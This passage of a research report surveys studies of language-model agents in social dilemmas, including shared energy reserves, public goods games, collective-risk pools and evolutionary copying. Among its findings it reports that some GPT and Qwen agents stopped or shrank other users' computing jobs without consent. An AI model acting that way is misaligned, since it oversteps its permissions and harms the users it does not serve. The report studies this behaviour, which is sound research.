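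The prompt told each agent to maintain its own supply for as long as the run lasted. It warned that draining the reserve would reduce future capacity for everyone, but did not tell agents to preserve it or help one another. The agents could not communicate or see what the others had done, and they did not know that the run would last 24 rounds. The table gives the reserve gap, averaged over ten runs. The gap is how far the reserve was below the level at which it regrows fastest, as a fraction of that level.

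| | Need 0.8 × peak regrowth | Need equal to peak | Need 1.1 × peak | Need 1.2 × peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.4-mini** | 0 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | 0 | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| **Grok 4.3** | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 |

Depletion began only once need exceeded peak regrowth. At the highest scarcity, requests in the first 12 rounds averaged 1.21 times peak regrowth across the three models, and 29 of the 30 groups effectively emptied the reserve. They then had to buy from the grid, and more than 93% of those purchases came in the second half of the run. The gap between need and peak regrowth was 1.83 kWh a night, so preventing this would have required each agent to switch off less than half a kilowatt-hour of the 3 it could spare.

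### Would self-interested users have drained it?

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues computed two reference policies for this game. In the first, a planner chooses one policy for all four users to maximise their combined service. In the second, which economists call open access, each user maximises its own service and ignores the effect on the others. In both, a kilowatt-hour bought from the grid counts as twice as bad as one switched off, and the reserve has value only for the electricity it will supply.

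Both calculations also use a discount factor, γ, which sets how much each round counts relative to the one before. At γ = 0.95, service ten rounds ahead counts about 60% as much as service now, and at γ = 0.90 about 35%. The planner sustains the reserve at both values. Self-interested users sustain it at 0.95, but at 0.90 they produce gaps of 0.36 and 0.58 in the two scarce conditions. Their gap reaches zero by γ = 0.94. Self-interest therefore did not force the agents to deplete the reserve, provided future service counts for enough.

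This conclusion is limited because the calculations consider only policies that contribute, request and switch off constant fractions, and the search for an equilibrium is approximate. The search also returns only one equilibrium for each setting, so a depleting equilibrium may also exist under the same rules. The agents may have reached that worse equilibrium, but if it doesn't exist, they weren't playing an equilibrium.

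The researchers describe the groups as behaving like impatient optimisers, but stress that they cannot infer how the models weigh the future. The rules suggest an even simpler explanation, that each agent may have stored its whole surplus, switched nothing off and requested whatever it still needed, without considering the reserve. Because the batteries start partly charged, four such agents would request 1.11 times peak regrowth over the first 12 rounds and empty the reserve at about round 14. Grok's groups also requested 1.11 times peak regrowth, and emptied the reserve at round 14.3 on average. The same habit does no damage when regrowth covers the agents' needs, so a healthy reserve in those conditions is weak evidence that agents were protecting it.

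Not every model followed this habit. GPT-5.4-mini requested less, at 1.04 times peak regrowth. Gemini requested more, at 1.48 times, probably because it kept less of its surplus in its own batteries. Gemini was also the only model that clearly improved with more reasoning effort, which cut its gap at the highest scarcity from 0.46 to 0.10. The other two showed no significant change.

### When reasoning leads to free-riding

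A public goods game turns the lake around, because players decide how much to put in instead of how much to take out. In the version that Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, used, seven agents receive 20 tokens in each of 15 rounds. If all seven pay into one pool and agent *i* contributes *c*ᵢ, its payoff before any rewards or punishments is

20 − *c*ᵢ + 1.6 × (*c*₁ + … + *c*₇)/7.

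A contributed token is worth 1.6 to the group but only 0.23 to the agent that gives it up, so each agent does better by keeping its own tokens. Yet each gets 32 if everyone contributes everything and only 20 if nobody contributes. In every round, the agents also chose between two pools, one of which let members pay to reward or punish each other.

Four conventional models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average, while reasoning models from OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini families contributed 5 to 13. Reasoning alone may not explain this gap, because the models also differ in other ways. Across o3-mini's three settings, more reasoning effort went with larger contributions, which rose from an average of 9.3 tokens at low effort to 12.6 at high effort, although its payoff fell.

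Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, compared models from the same family in a single-round, four-player game. Each player contributed either everything or nothing, and the game doubled the contributions and shared them equally. The table shows how many times each model contributed in 100 trials.

| | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
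| **OpenAI** (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| **Google** (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| **DeepSeek** (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| **Anthropic** (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on) | 99 | 93 |

The Anthropic row comes closest to comparing the same model with and without reasoning, and it shows by far the smallest drop among the models that usually contributed. Li and Shirado also tested a single model, GPT-4o, which contributed in 96% of trials without extra steps and 33% when made to work through 15 steps before choosing. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to ensure self-interest, so the procedure may have added a goal as well as more reasoning.

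Better calculation can increase cooperation in one game and reduce it in another, with no change in what the model values. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict van Erven and colleagues, who found that reasoning helped in GovSim. An agent that thinks ahead in GovSim's lake game will see that a large catch soon reduces its own income. In a single round of the public goods game, it will see that contributing always lowers its own payoff.

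Repetition should bring the two games closer together, since players can respond to one another's past choices. Li and Shirado therefore also ran ten rounds, telling the agents only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of four o1 agents kept contributing about 20% of the time and earned an average of 740 points each, compared with 3,932 in groups of four GPT-4o agents. In groups with two of each model, o1 contributed more than it did in all-o1 groups, GPT-4o contributed less than it did in all-GPT-4o groups, and the overall rate ended below 50%.

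### Longer memories

Cooperation should be easier to sustain if agents expect to meet again many times. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, a player who defects against a cooperator gains one extra point. If the partner then defects forever, the first player gets one point less in every later round. If each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, an average of 99 more rounds will follow, so the threat of retaliation can make cooperation an equilibrium.

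Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, tested seven models under these conditions in four social dilemmas of up to 500 rounds. They told agents to maximise their long-term total and varied how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80. Agents with no history often defected, as one would expect when they cannot respond to a partner's actions. A short history usually raised cooperation, but longer ones lowered it in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 92% of the time when it could see two past rounds and 21% when it could see 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or more throughout.

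When Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with an equally long, invented record of cooperation, cooperation largely recovered, so the length of the prompt was not the main cause of the decline. A plausible explanation is that one defection stays in view for dozens of rounds and prompts retaliation, which adds more defections to the record. Removing explicit reasoning often reduced the decline.

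The kind of reasoning also affects how much agents cooperate. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on reasoning that emphasised long-term consequences in the public goods game. With 80 rounds visible, its cooperation rate rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, including three it had not trained on. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned partly to cooperate as well as to look ahead.

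### Being told that the other agent is similar

Copies of one model often make the same choice, and an agent that knows this may have a reason to cooperate even in a single round. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma, an agent expects its partner to match a decision to cooperate with probability *b*, and otherwise to defect. Cooperating is then worth 2*b*, while defecting against a partner who also defects is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *b* is above one half. This argument is controversial because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and a player who considers only what it can cause will still defect.

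In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models a similarity score between 0% and 100% before a single prisoner's dilemma. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models moved from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at high scores, making the full switch between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation rate peaked at 70% when the score was 80%, then fell as the score rose further.

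The models' written reasoning often treated the score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, which fits the calculation above. Some responses are harder to explain this way. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when told that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude responded to scores generated from random noise. Similarity was also a much weaker basis for cooperation when there were more than two players, which limits its use for a shared resource. The energy agents were never told that the other three users were copies of them.

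### One agent per user, or one for everyone

Separate agents can waste a shared resource for reasons other than greed. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving all users with teams in which each user had their own agent. Its 77 scenarios covered a shared computing budget, a queue for merging software changes, a full clinic calendar, and group orders and bookings. Demand always exceeded supply, and the users had no common goal.

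The gap was widest for the computing budget, which 4 to 16 researchers' agents shared overnight. The score is the value of completed jobs as a percentage of the highest achievable value.

| | Separate agents, no messages | Separate agents, with messages | One coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 7% | 30% | 64% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 2% | 12% | 32% |

Many agents in these teams took too little. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share that ever acted fell from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 66% to 10% for Sonnet 5. Other agents interfered with their peers. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, so scoring runs on group value alone would reward behaviour that the affected users would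 probably object to.

Elsewhere the cause was timing. In the group orders, one user's agent almost always sent its request to the agent placing the order, but that agent could see the request at checkout only 47% to 67% of the time. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. In the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on second-hand information raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%.

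A coordinator sees every request and negotiates with no one, so its advantage over separate agents doesn't show how selfish they were. In the computing budget task, teams of Claude agents serving four or eight users did better than the coordinator once they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. Much of the separate agents' shortfall therefore came from nobody setting priorities, which would be a problem even if every agent wanted the best result for the group.

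### Why the studies disagree

The experiments differ in which models they use, how long agents expect to interact, what goal the agents receive and whether they can talk. Few studies vary more than one of these at a time.

A known last round removes the threat of retaliation, but models react to it differently. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. Results from games with a fixed end may therefore be a worse guide to open-ended play for Gemini 3 Pro than for Claude Opus 4.6.

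The agents' goals differ just as much. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues stated no goal, Liu and colleagues asked for the highest long-term total, and the energy agents had to protect their own supply. An agent that free-rides is failing to follow instructions only if the instructions asked for something else. An agent with no stated goal may contribute by default and stop once a user asks it to maximise the user's own return.

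Communication helped in GovSim and with the computing budget. The energy agents had no communication. In the clinic, however, Opus 5 teams had a higher success rate without direct messages (81%) than with them (70%), perhaps because they could still share information through patients' notes. Whether a channel helps seems to depend on what agents need to learn from one another and whether they read that information in time.

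Newer models cooperate more than older ones in some product lines and less in others. Affonso found that cooperation among OpenAI's small models fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8% for Gemini 2.0 to 57% for Gemini 3. Upgrading an agent within the same product line could therefore make a group more or less cooperative, even if the agent's instructions stay the same.

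## Do agents respond to the stakes or follow a fixed habit?

An agent that cooperates because the stakes justify it should stop when cooperation no longer benefits it, while an agent with a fixed habit will continue. The two can behave identically in any single setting. Huynh and colleagues tried to tell them apart using the pool game described earlier, in which six players with 40 units each have ten rounds to contribute a total of 120. The researchers varied *p*, the probability that a group that falls short loses all its remaining units. The fair share, an equal split of the target, is 20 units each, or 2 a round.

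### When is the target worth reaching?

All six players paying nothing is an equilibrium at every risk level. One player can add at most 40 units, which is too little to save the group, so a player who pays alone loses money.

The other kind of equilibrium has the pool at exactly 120. A player who has paid *x* then keeps 40 − *x* for certain. If that player pays less, the pool misses the target, and in that case the best choice is to pay nothing at all, which leaves 40 with probability 1 − *p*. Paying *x* is therefore a best response only if

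40 − *x* ≥ 40(1 − *p*), or *x* ≤ 40*p*.

Six payments of at most 40*p* add up to at most 240*p*, which covers the target only when *p* is at least 1/2. At exactly 1/2, everyone has to pay 20 to reach the target. At 0.9, a player can pay up to 36, which makes many unequal splits equilibria too.

The best choice for the group also changes at *p* = 1/2. A group that pays nothing expects to keep 240(1 − *p*) units, and a group that pays exactly 120 keeps 120, which is more only when *p* is above 1/2. The threshold is the same for each player because, in an equal split, the group misses the target if any one player pays nothing. Each player therefore chooses between keeping 20 for certain and expecting to keep 40(1 − *p*), which are the group's amounts divided by six. Below 1/2, a player who cares about average payoffs should pay nothing, whether selfish or devoted to the group. Above 1/2, the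 game resembles the stag hunt, with a good equilibrium and a bad one.

The cleanest tests for a habit are situations where paying is a dominated action. This is the case in a game with no risk, and also once the pool has reached 120 or can no longer reach it (and *p* is below 1). Any payment then lowers the payer's own payoff and helps nobody, regardless of the payer's beliefs about the others or its aversion to risk.

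### Five models at eleven levels of risk

Huynh and colleagues first filled all six positions with copies of one model and ran ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The table shows how much each copy paid at three of these levels and the results across all eleven. The last column averages over the chance of a catastrophe.

| | Paid at *p* = 0 | Paid at *p* = 0.1 | Paid at *p* = 0.9 | Games reaching target | Units kept per player |
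|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 18.9 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 19.2 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 5.0 |
| **Best for the group** | 0 | 0 | 20 | – | 25.5 |

Every model except Grok paid about the fair share at every positive risk level. Their average payments above and below the threshold differed by at most 0.2 units, whereas under the best policy they would differ by 20. Every model except Luna also paid when there was no risk, about as much as at any other level. Luna's payments depended on whether there was any risk, but not on whether that risk was 10% or 90%.

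People respond more to the stakes than agents do. In the original experiment with these rules, human groups reached the target in half of their games when the risk was 90% and in none when it was 10%. Those players had an extra reason to pay, because a successful group's money paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change, as *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* recounts.

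### Three ways to lose

Claude, Gemini and Luna lost most by paying for a target that was not worth reaching. At a risk of 10%, each Gemini copy kept 20 units, but it could have expected 36 if it had paid nothing. The same behaviour was optimal when the risk was above the threshold that made the target worth reaching.

Grok's groups reached the target of 120 in round seven on average, but each copy then contributed another 13 units unnecessarily. Grok and Gemini both reached the target in every game, so their success rates are the same, although Gemini kept four times as much. Willis and colleagues found a similar excess in a simpler collective-risk game, where the group does best if only half its members cooperate. Groups made up mostly of agents told to favour the group cooperated too much.

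In the last round, 95% of Qwen's copies contributed nothing. Every one of its groups would have reached the target if each copy had repeated its previous move. At a risk of 90%, each copy's expected payoff was about 2 units instead of 20. Most human groups in the original experiment also missed the target by a small margin, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*.

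Luna also missed the target in 23 of 100 games with positive risk, because too many copies left the last payment to the others. Over all games with the standard prompt, it skipped the last payment 2% of the time when the group needed everyone to pay, but 53% of the time when the other five could reach the target without it. Skipping in the second case is sensible for one agent, but dangerous when all six are copies that may do the same. Luna groups that entered the last round with exactly 108 units reached the target in 92% of games. Those that entered with 110 to 118 units succeeded in only 27%, even though they needed less.

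### Removing the hints and stating the goal

The standard prompt may have encouraged these payments. It called the pool a "climate account", said the group "must" reach its target, mentioned twice that an equal split meant 2 a round, and never told the player what to aim for. Huynh and colleagues changed these features separately.

Deleting the two mentions of the equal split raised Qwen's payments from 18.4 to 34.8 units, averaged over three risk levels, and did not significantly lower any model's payments. Qwen's groups then reached the target in every game instead of none, but the amount each copy could expect to keep fell by about half, from 10.8 to 5.2 units. Gemini still paid exactly 2 units a round, which an agent can work out by dividing the target by the number of players and then by the number of rounds.

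When Huynh and colleagues used neutral wording, calling the climate account a shared account and the target a threshold, four models still paid at zero risk. That changed only when the researchers also told the player, in an opening paragraph, that nothing mattered to it except its own final cash payoff.

| | *p* = 0, neutral wording | *p* = 0, goal stated | *p* = 0.1, goal stated | *p* = 0.9, goal stated |
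|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini may therefore have paid at zero risk because the prompt stated no goal and they took the goal to be reaching the threshold. This seems more likely than an inability to recognize that the money was wasted. Luna was the only model that moved from a low payment at low risk to the fair share at high risk, but even its low payments were wasted, since none of its groups reached the threshold at 10% risk. Grok kept overpaying here, but it paid only 20.6 units under one rewording of the standard prompt, so its overpayment depends on the wording.

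The experiment tested only one goal paragraph, which gave agents a selfish goal. No matching version told them to maximise the group's payoff, so the experiment cannot show whether stating a different goal would also have reduced the waste.

### Correct answers, unchanged payments

In 150 further games with the standard prompt, Huynh and colleagues questioned one agent in separate calls that did not affect play. All five models answered every question about the rules correctly. The harder question was which plan leaves more cash on average, paying 2 every round and reaching the target or paying nothing and missing it. Paying nothing leaves more at a risk of 10%, paying leaves more at 90%, and the two plans leave the same amount at 50%.

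Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. The agents from these three models that answered the questions still paid an average of 20.1 units when the risk was 10% and 20.3 when it was 90%. Qwen's agents answered at every risk level that paying nothing was better, but still paid 18 units.

The question gave the agents part of the reasoning by naming the two plans and prompting a comparison, which a request for a move doesn't do. Agents choosing a move were also told to give only the decision, while agents answering a question were told only not to add text after the answer, so they could reason before it. That difference may matter, because *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a study of agents in a small grid world, found that the gap between what a model represents and what it does narrows after reasoning.

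In other games, too, models often fail to act optimally on information they encode. Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, trained linear models to read facts such as an opponent's strategy from the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. Acting optimally on those readings would have raised the language models' payoffs in about 95% of games. Writing the readings into the prompt had more influence on the language models' actions but did not consistently raise their payoffs, so missing information was not the only problem.

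Sensitivity to risk varies between models. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had models play companies racing to develop AI. Unsafe development is faster, but a winner that used it may lose everything. The researchers set the maximum risk of this at 10%, 60% or 90%. An evolutionary model of the game predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at these levels. In one version of the story, the small model Qwen2.5-7B never chose unsafe development at any risk level. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time, so it may not have understood the trade-off. By contrast, the assigned risk was the best predictor of two Gemini models' choices.

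### Could the agents simply dislike risk?

A player who hates risk might prefer 20 units for certain to a 90% chance of 40, even though the gamble is worth 36 on average. Economists often describe such a player with the utility function *w*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), where *w* is final cash and γ measures risk aversion. For γ below 1, the player prefers the certain 20 if

20^(1 − γ) ≥ (1 − *p*) × 40^(1 − γ), or γ ≥ 1 − log₂(1/(1 − *p*)).

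At a risk of 10%, γ must be at least 0.85, which is strong risk aversion. If the 40 units are all the player has, a player with a γ of 0.85 would accept a certain payment of about 0.4 units instead of a coin toss for 40 units or nothing.

Risk aversion cannot explain why four of the models paid under the standard prompt even when there was no risk. It could explain the behaviour of Luna under that prompt, and of Claude and Gemini once the prompt stated a goal. These agents paid almost nothing at zero risk and the fair share at 10% risk, as a very risk-averse player would. They correctly answered a question about average cash, but that doesn't rule out risk aversion, because a risk-averse player cares about more than the average.

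Measuring the models' risk aversion directly could help settle the matter. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) estimates it from a model's certainty equivalent, the sure payment that the model treats as equal to a gamble. If Claude or Gemini turned down a sure 5 units for the coin toss above, risk aversion would be a poor explanation of what they paid. Models do respond to risk in other tasks. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that their decisions became more cautious as the risk they perceived rose, though some models reacted more strongly than others. The flat payments in the pool game may therefore be partly due to its structure, since a target and a fixed number of rounds could make an equal split a focal point, the obvious amount to pay.

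### Partners that follow a script

Huynh and colleagues tested whether agents respond to one another by having one model play 1,000 games with five simple programs, at risks from 10% to 90%. The programs always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4, or copied the group's average, which in practice meant always paying 2. The model saw the programs' payments but did not know they were scripted.

If the partners always pay 0, the group can't reach the target, and if they always pay 4, they reach it without the agent's help. In both cases, the agent's best response is to pay nothing. If the partners always pay 2, its best response is to pay nothing when the risk is below 1/2 and exactly 20 in total when the risk is above 1/2.

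The agents played optimally in 186 of the 1,000 games, and in all 186 they paid exactly 20. Paying 20 was a best response in 300 games, so they played optimally in 62% of those and in none of the other 700. Every agent paid something in every game.

Counting perfect games is a harsh measure, since an agent has to see a few rounds before it can know how its partners behave. Luna paid only 4.5 units with partners who always paid 4, which is close to the best a learner could do. Uncertainty about partners can't justify payments made after the outcome is settled, usually from round seven on. The table gives the average units paid per game.

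| | Before settled, partners pay 0 | Before settled, partners pay 4 | After settled, partners pay 0 | After settled, partners pay 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 7.7 | 14.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 13.6 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 17.8 | 12.3 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 19.6 | 16.7 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

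Claude, Gemini and Luna almost always stopped paying. Qwen and Grok continued, and neither fear of risk nor concern for the group can explain why. The two models may have lost track of the total, because the prompt listed past payments without adding them up. The other three evidently worked out the total, at least approximately.

Claude, Gemini and Luna reacted to what their partners did and to whether payment could still matter, but hardly at all to how much was at stake, so "fixed habit" is too simple a description for most of these models. Across the partners that paid fixed amounts, the type of partner accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in what each model except Grok paid. Risk, including any effect that differed between partners, accounted for at most 5%, compared with 50% for a player who always chose the best response.

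Grok came closer to a pure habit. Before it had seen any partner move, it opened with 4 in about half of its games with scripted partners and with 2 in the rest, and it then mostly repeated that move. The opening accounted for 74% of the variation in its total. Huynh and colleagues also fitted a small decision tree to each model's moves in all games with the standard prompt. The trees predicted 87% to 99% of decisions, and removing the risk level from their inputs made them no less accurate.

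### One defector in the last round

A habit that works among copies of one model can fail in a mixed group. Huynh and colleagues ran 1,500 games in which two models shared the six positions. With one Qwen agent in the group, five Gemini agents succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, and five Luna agents in only 9. When the pool was at 108 before the last round, so that everyone had to pay 2, Qwen paid nothing 92% of the time and Gemini paid nothing 0.1% of the time.

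Of the 323 failed groups that included Qwen, 298 would have reached the target if the Qwen agents had contributed 2 in the last round and every other move had stayed the same. This count comes from recalculating recorded games, which doesn't test what the other agents would have done.

Groups of five Claude or five Grok agents plus one Qwen agent reached the target in all 30 games. Each Claude agent contributes about one unit more than its fair share. In a mixed group, the extra units from five Claude agents cover the 2 units that Qwen withholds, though the extra looks slightly wasteful when Claude plays only with copies of itself. An exact split reaches the target with the smallest total contribution, but it leaves no margin for another agent's mistake.

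Larger overcontributions encourage others to contribute less. When grouped with five Grok agents, Claude contributed 16.1 units, Gemini 14.6 and Luna 10.5. Claude and Gemini mostly stopped once the pool was full, whereas Luna contributed less from early on. An agent that contributes less than the others in its group keeps more on average, whether or not the group succeeds, so imitation can favour the smallest contributor.

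Grok's overpayment and Qwen's early exit partly offset each other when the two models played together. Groups of one Grok agent and five Qwen agents reached the target in 25 of 30 games, while groups of six Qwen agents never reached it at the same risk levels. At a risk of 90%, the expected payoff in the mixed group was 8.8 units for the Grok agent and 13.5 for each Qwen agent. In groups made up of a single model, it was 2.6 for a Grok agent and 2.2 for a Qwen agent.

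## Which agents spread when users copy the most successful?

If enough users copy agents that contribute less than the rest of their group, the mix of agents changes, and so does the outcome for everyone. Researchers study this with models from evolutionary biology, in which copying replaces reproduction.

### How copying changes a population

Under the Fermi rule, the probability that a user copies a randomly chosen peer's agent is

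1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where Δ is the peer's payoff minus the user's own, and β sets how strongly users react to the difference. If the peer earned 2 points more and β is 1, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2)), or 88%. If the peer earned 2 points less, it is 12%. With β at 0.25, the 88% would fall to 62%, and with β at 4 it would rise to almost 100%.

Now suppose a large population uses two types of agent, A and B, and *x* is the share using A. Only a comparison between an A user and a B user can change *x*, and such comparisons are most common when the two types are equally common. When payoff differences are small, the average effect of the Fermi rule is proportional to

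d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)(*f*_A − *f*_B),

where *f*_A and *f*_B are the average payoffs of the two types. This is the replicator equation, and the process it describes is called replicator dynamics. A type spreads if it earns more than the other.

An attractor is a state that the population moves toward from any nearby state. In the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this report, cooperators earn 2*x* on average when a share *x* of the population cooperates, and defectors earn 2*x* + 1. Defectors are always 1 point ahead, so universal defection is the only attractor. In the stag hunt, when a share *x* hunts stag, stag hunters earn 4*x* on average and hare hunters earn *x* + 2. Stag hunting spreads if *x* starts above 2/3 and disappears if *x* starts below, so there are two attractors, one where everyone hunts stag and one where everyone hunts hare.

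### Copying among 512 users

Willis and colleagues simulated this process with strategies written by Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. They instructed each model to be collective or selfish, using synonyms such as "prosocial" and "opportunistic", and had the resulting strategies turned into code. They used 512 strategies for each combination of model, instruction and game, or 9,216 in total. The agents could see how many others had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones.

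In the public goods game, each cooperator gives up 1 point, which the game doubles and divides equally among the group. In the collective-risk game, everyone gets 2 points if at least half the group cooperates, and each defector keeps 1 point either way. In the shared-resource game, defectors take twice as much as cooperators. The resource refills if everyone cooperates and runs out after one round if everyone defects.

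The 512 users played in groups of either 4 or 64, then compared results and copied one another. The table shows the final welfare efficiency, which is the total payoff rescaled so that 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best. The main results use β = 1.

| | β = 0.25 | β = 1 | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods, groups of 4** | 71% | 65% | 49% |
| **Public goods, groups of 64** | 19% | 4% | 1% |
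| **Collective risk, groups of 4** | 67% | 57% | 56% |
| **Collective risk, groups of 64** | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| **Shared resource, groups of 4** | 83% | 91% | 94% |
| **Shared resource, groups of 64** | 24% | 15% | 8% |

Large groups did much worse in every game. They scored 4% in the public goods game and 23% in the collective-risk game, where 23% is about what a group would score if everyone defected. The total in the collective-risk game is lowest when the number of cooperators is one short of half, because they then give up points without any benefit.

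Stronger copying usually reduced the share of users with collective agents, but didn't always reduce welfare. In groups of four sharing a resource, that share fell from 61% to 12% as the strength of copying, β, rose from 0.25 to 4, while welfare efficiency rose from 83% to 94%. At β = 4, 87% of users had selfish Gemini agents, which do well in small groups even when everyone uses them. Gemini's selfish strategies were also more likely than the other models' to start by cooperating. The number of users who ask for selfish agents would therefore be a poor predictor of how well a group does.

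### How small groups can protect cooperators

When groups are small, some will by chance contain only collective agents, and these groups will earn more than others. If half of all users have collective agents, a collective agent in a group of four will find that the other three members are also collective one time in eight. In a group of 64, the other members will almost never all be collective. Willis and colleagues suggested that this process, known as group selection, helps explain why cooperation can survive in small groups.

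Chance alone would not protect agents that always cooperate. In the public goods game with groups of four, an agent that gives up 1 point gets back only half a point, so a defector is half a point ahead on average however many others cooperate. But an agent that cooperates conditionally can do better. Suppose that some agents cooperate in the first of 20 rounds and continue only as long as everyone else does, while the rest always defect. A conditional cooperator gives up a little in the first round, then earns 1 extra point in each of the other 19 rounds if its whole group is of the same type. If their share of the population is *x*, conditional cooperators earn more than defectors when

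19*x*^(*n* − 1) > 1 − 2/*n*,

where *n* is the size of the group. With groups of four, *x* must be above about 30%. With groups of 64, it must be above about 95%. Universal cooperation is an attractor in both cases, but a population that starts with equal numbers of both types will reach it only in the small groups.

Many of the collective strategies were conditional in this way, though usually more forgiving. A typical one from GPT-5.4 Mini cooperated until fewer than half the group cooperated, then defected until cooperation recovered. The results also changed little when users played 16 games between comparisons instead of four. In groups of four, the public goods game ended at 63% efficiency instead of 65%. Cooperation therefore did not depend on a few users whose agents happened to meet only cooperators.

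In the public goods game, larger groups also reduced an agent's return on each point it contributed, from 0.5 points in a group of four to 0.03 in a group of 64. Keeping that return constant across group sizes would show how much of the damage comes from group size itself.

### Do newer models make the outcome worse?

Willis and colleagues stated in the abstract of their paper's first version, from February 2026, that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when agents put individual gain first. This claim does not appear in the later version's abstract.

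The evidence for it was weak. The first version compared six models, but age was not the only difference between the older and newer ones. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B were not reasoning models and could not turn some of their own strategies into working code, so the strategies that remained were probably simpler. Mistral also wrote much the same strategies whether the instruction was collective or exploitative, so its better results under exploitative instructions may show only that it ignored them. The later version tested one model from each of three companies, so it included no older models for comparison.

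The most successful model also changed between versions. In the first, exploitative agents from Claude Haiku 4.5 were the most common type at the end of all 100 runs of the public goods game, for both group sizes. In the later version, with 16 games between comparisons and groups of 64, selfish agents from GPT-5.4 Mini made up 66% of the population and those from Claude 6%. The rival models and the copying rule had both changed, so neither result shows which model would win in general.

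*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that a bias toward cooperation survived selection in a population of 12, and noted that this appears to conflict with the claim about newer models. It used the method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025), in which models write strategies for a two-player repeated prisoner's dilemma. The two findings could both be correct, because retaliation in a two-player game hurts only the defector, while in a group where agents can't tell who defected, it also hurts cooperators.

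### Comparing results within one group or across many

Huynh and colleagues also applied the Fermi rule to the pool game, in which six players must together contribute 120 units or risk losing what they have kept. They used the average payoffs from games they had already run with different mixtures of two models to calculate which models would spread, rather than asking models to write strategies.

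Each calculation starts with a pool of users who all have the same model. One user then adopts a different model, which either takes over the whole pool or disappears before another is introduced. Repeating this gives the long-run share of time the pool spends with each model. The table compares a pool of six users, all playing in one group, with a pool of 30 users, playing in randomly chosen groups of six. The success rates are averages over groups that each contain copies of a single model, weighted by the time the pool spends with that model.

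| | Risk 10% | Risk 50% | Risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Most common model, pool of 6** | Qwen3-235B (89% of the time) | Qwen3-235B (66%) | Qwen3-235B (47%) |
| **Groups reaching the target, pool of 6** | 9% | 28% | 47% |
| **Most common model, pool of 30** | Qwen3-235B (100%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (100%) |
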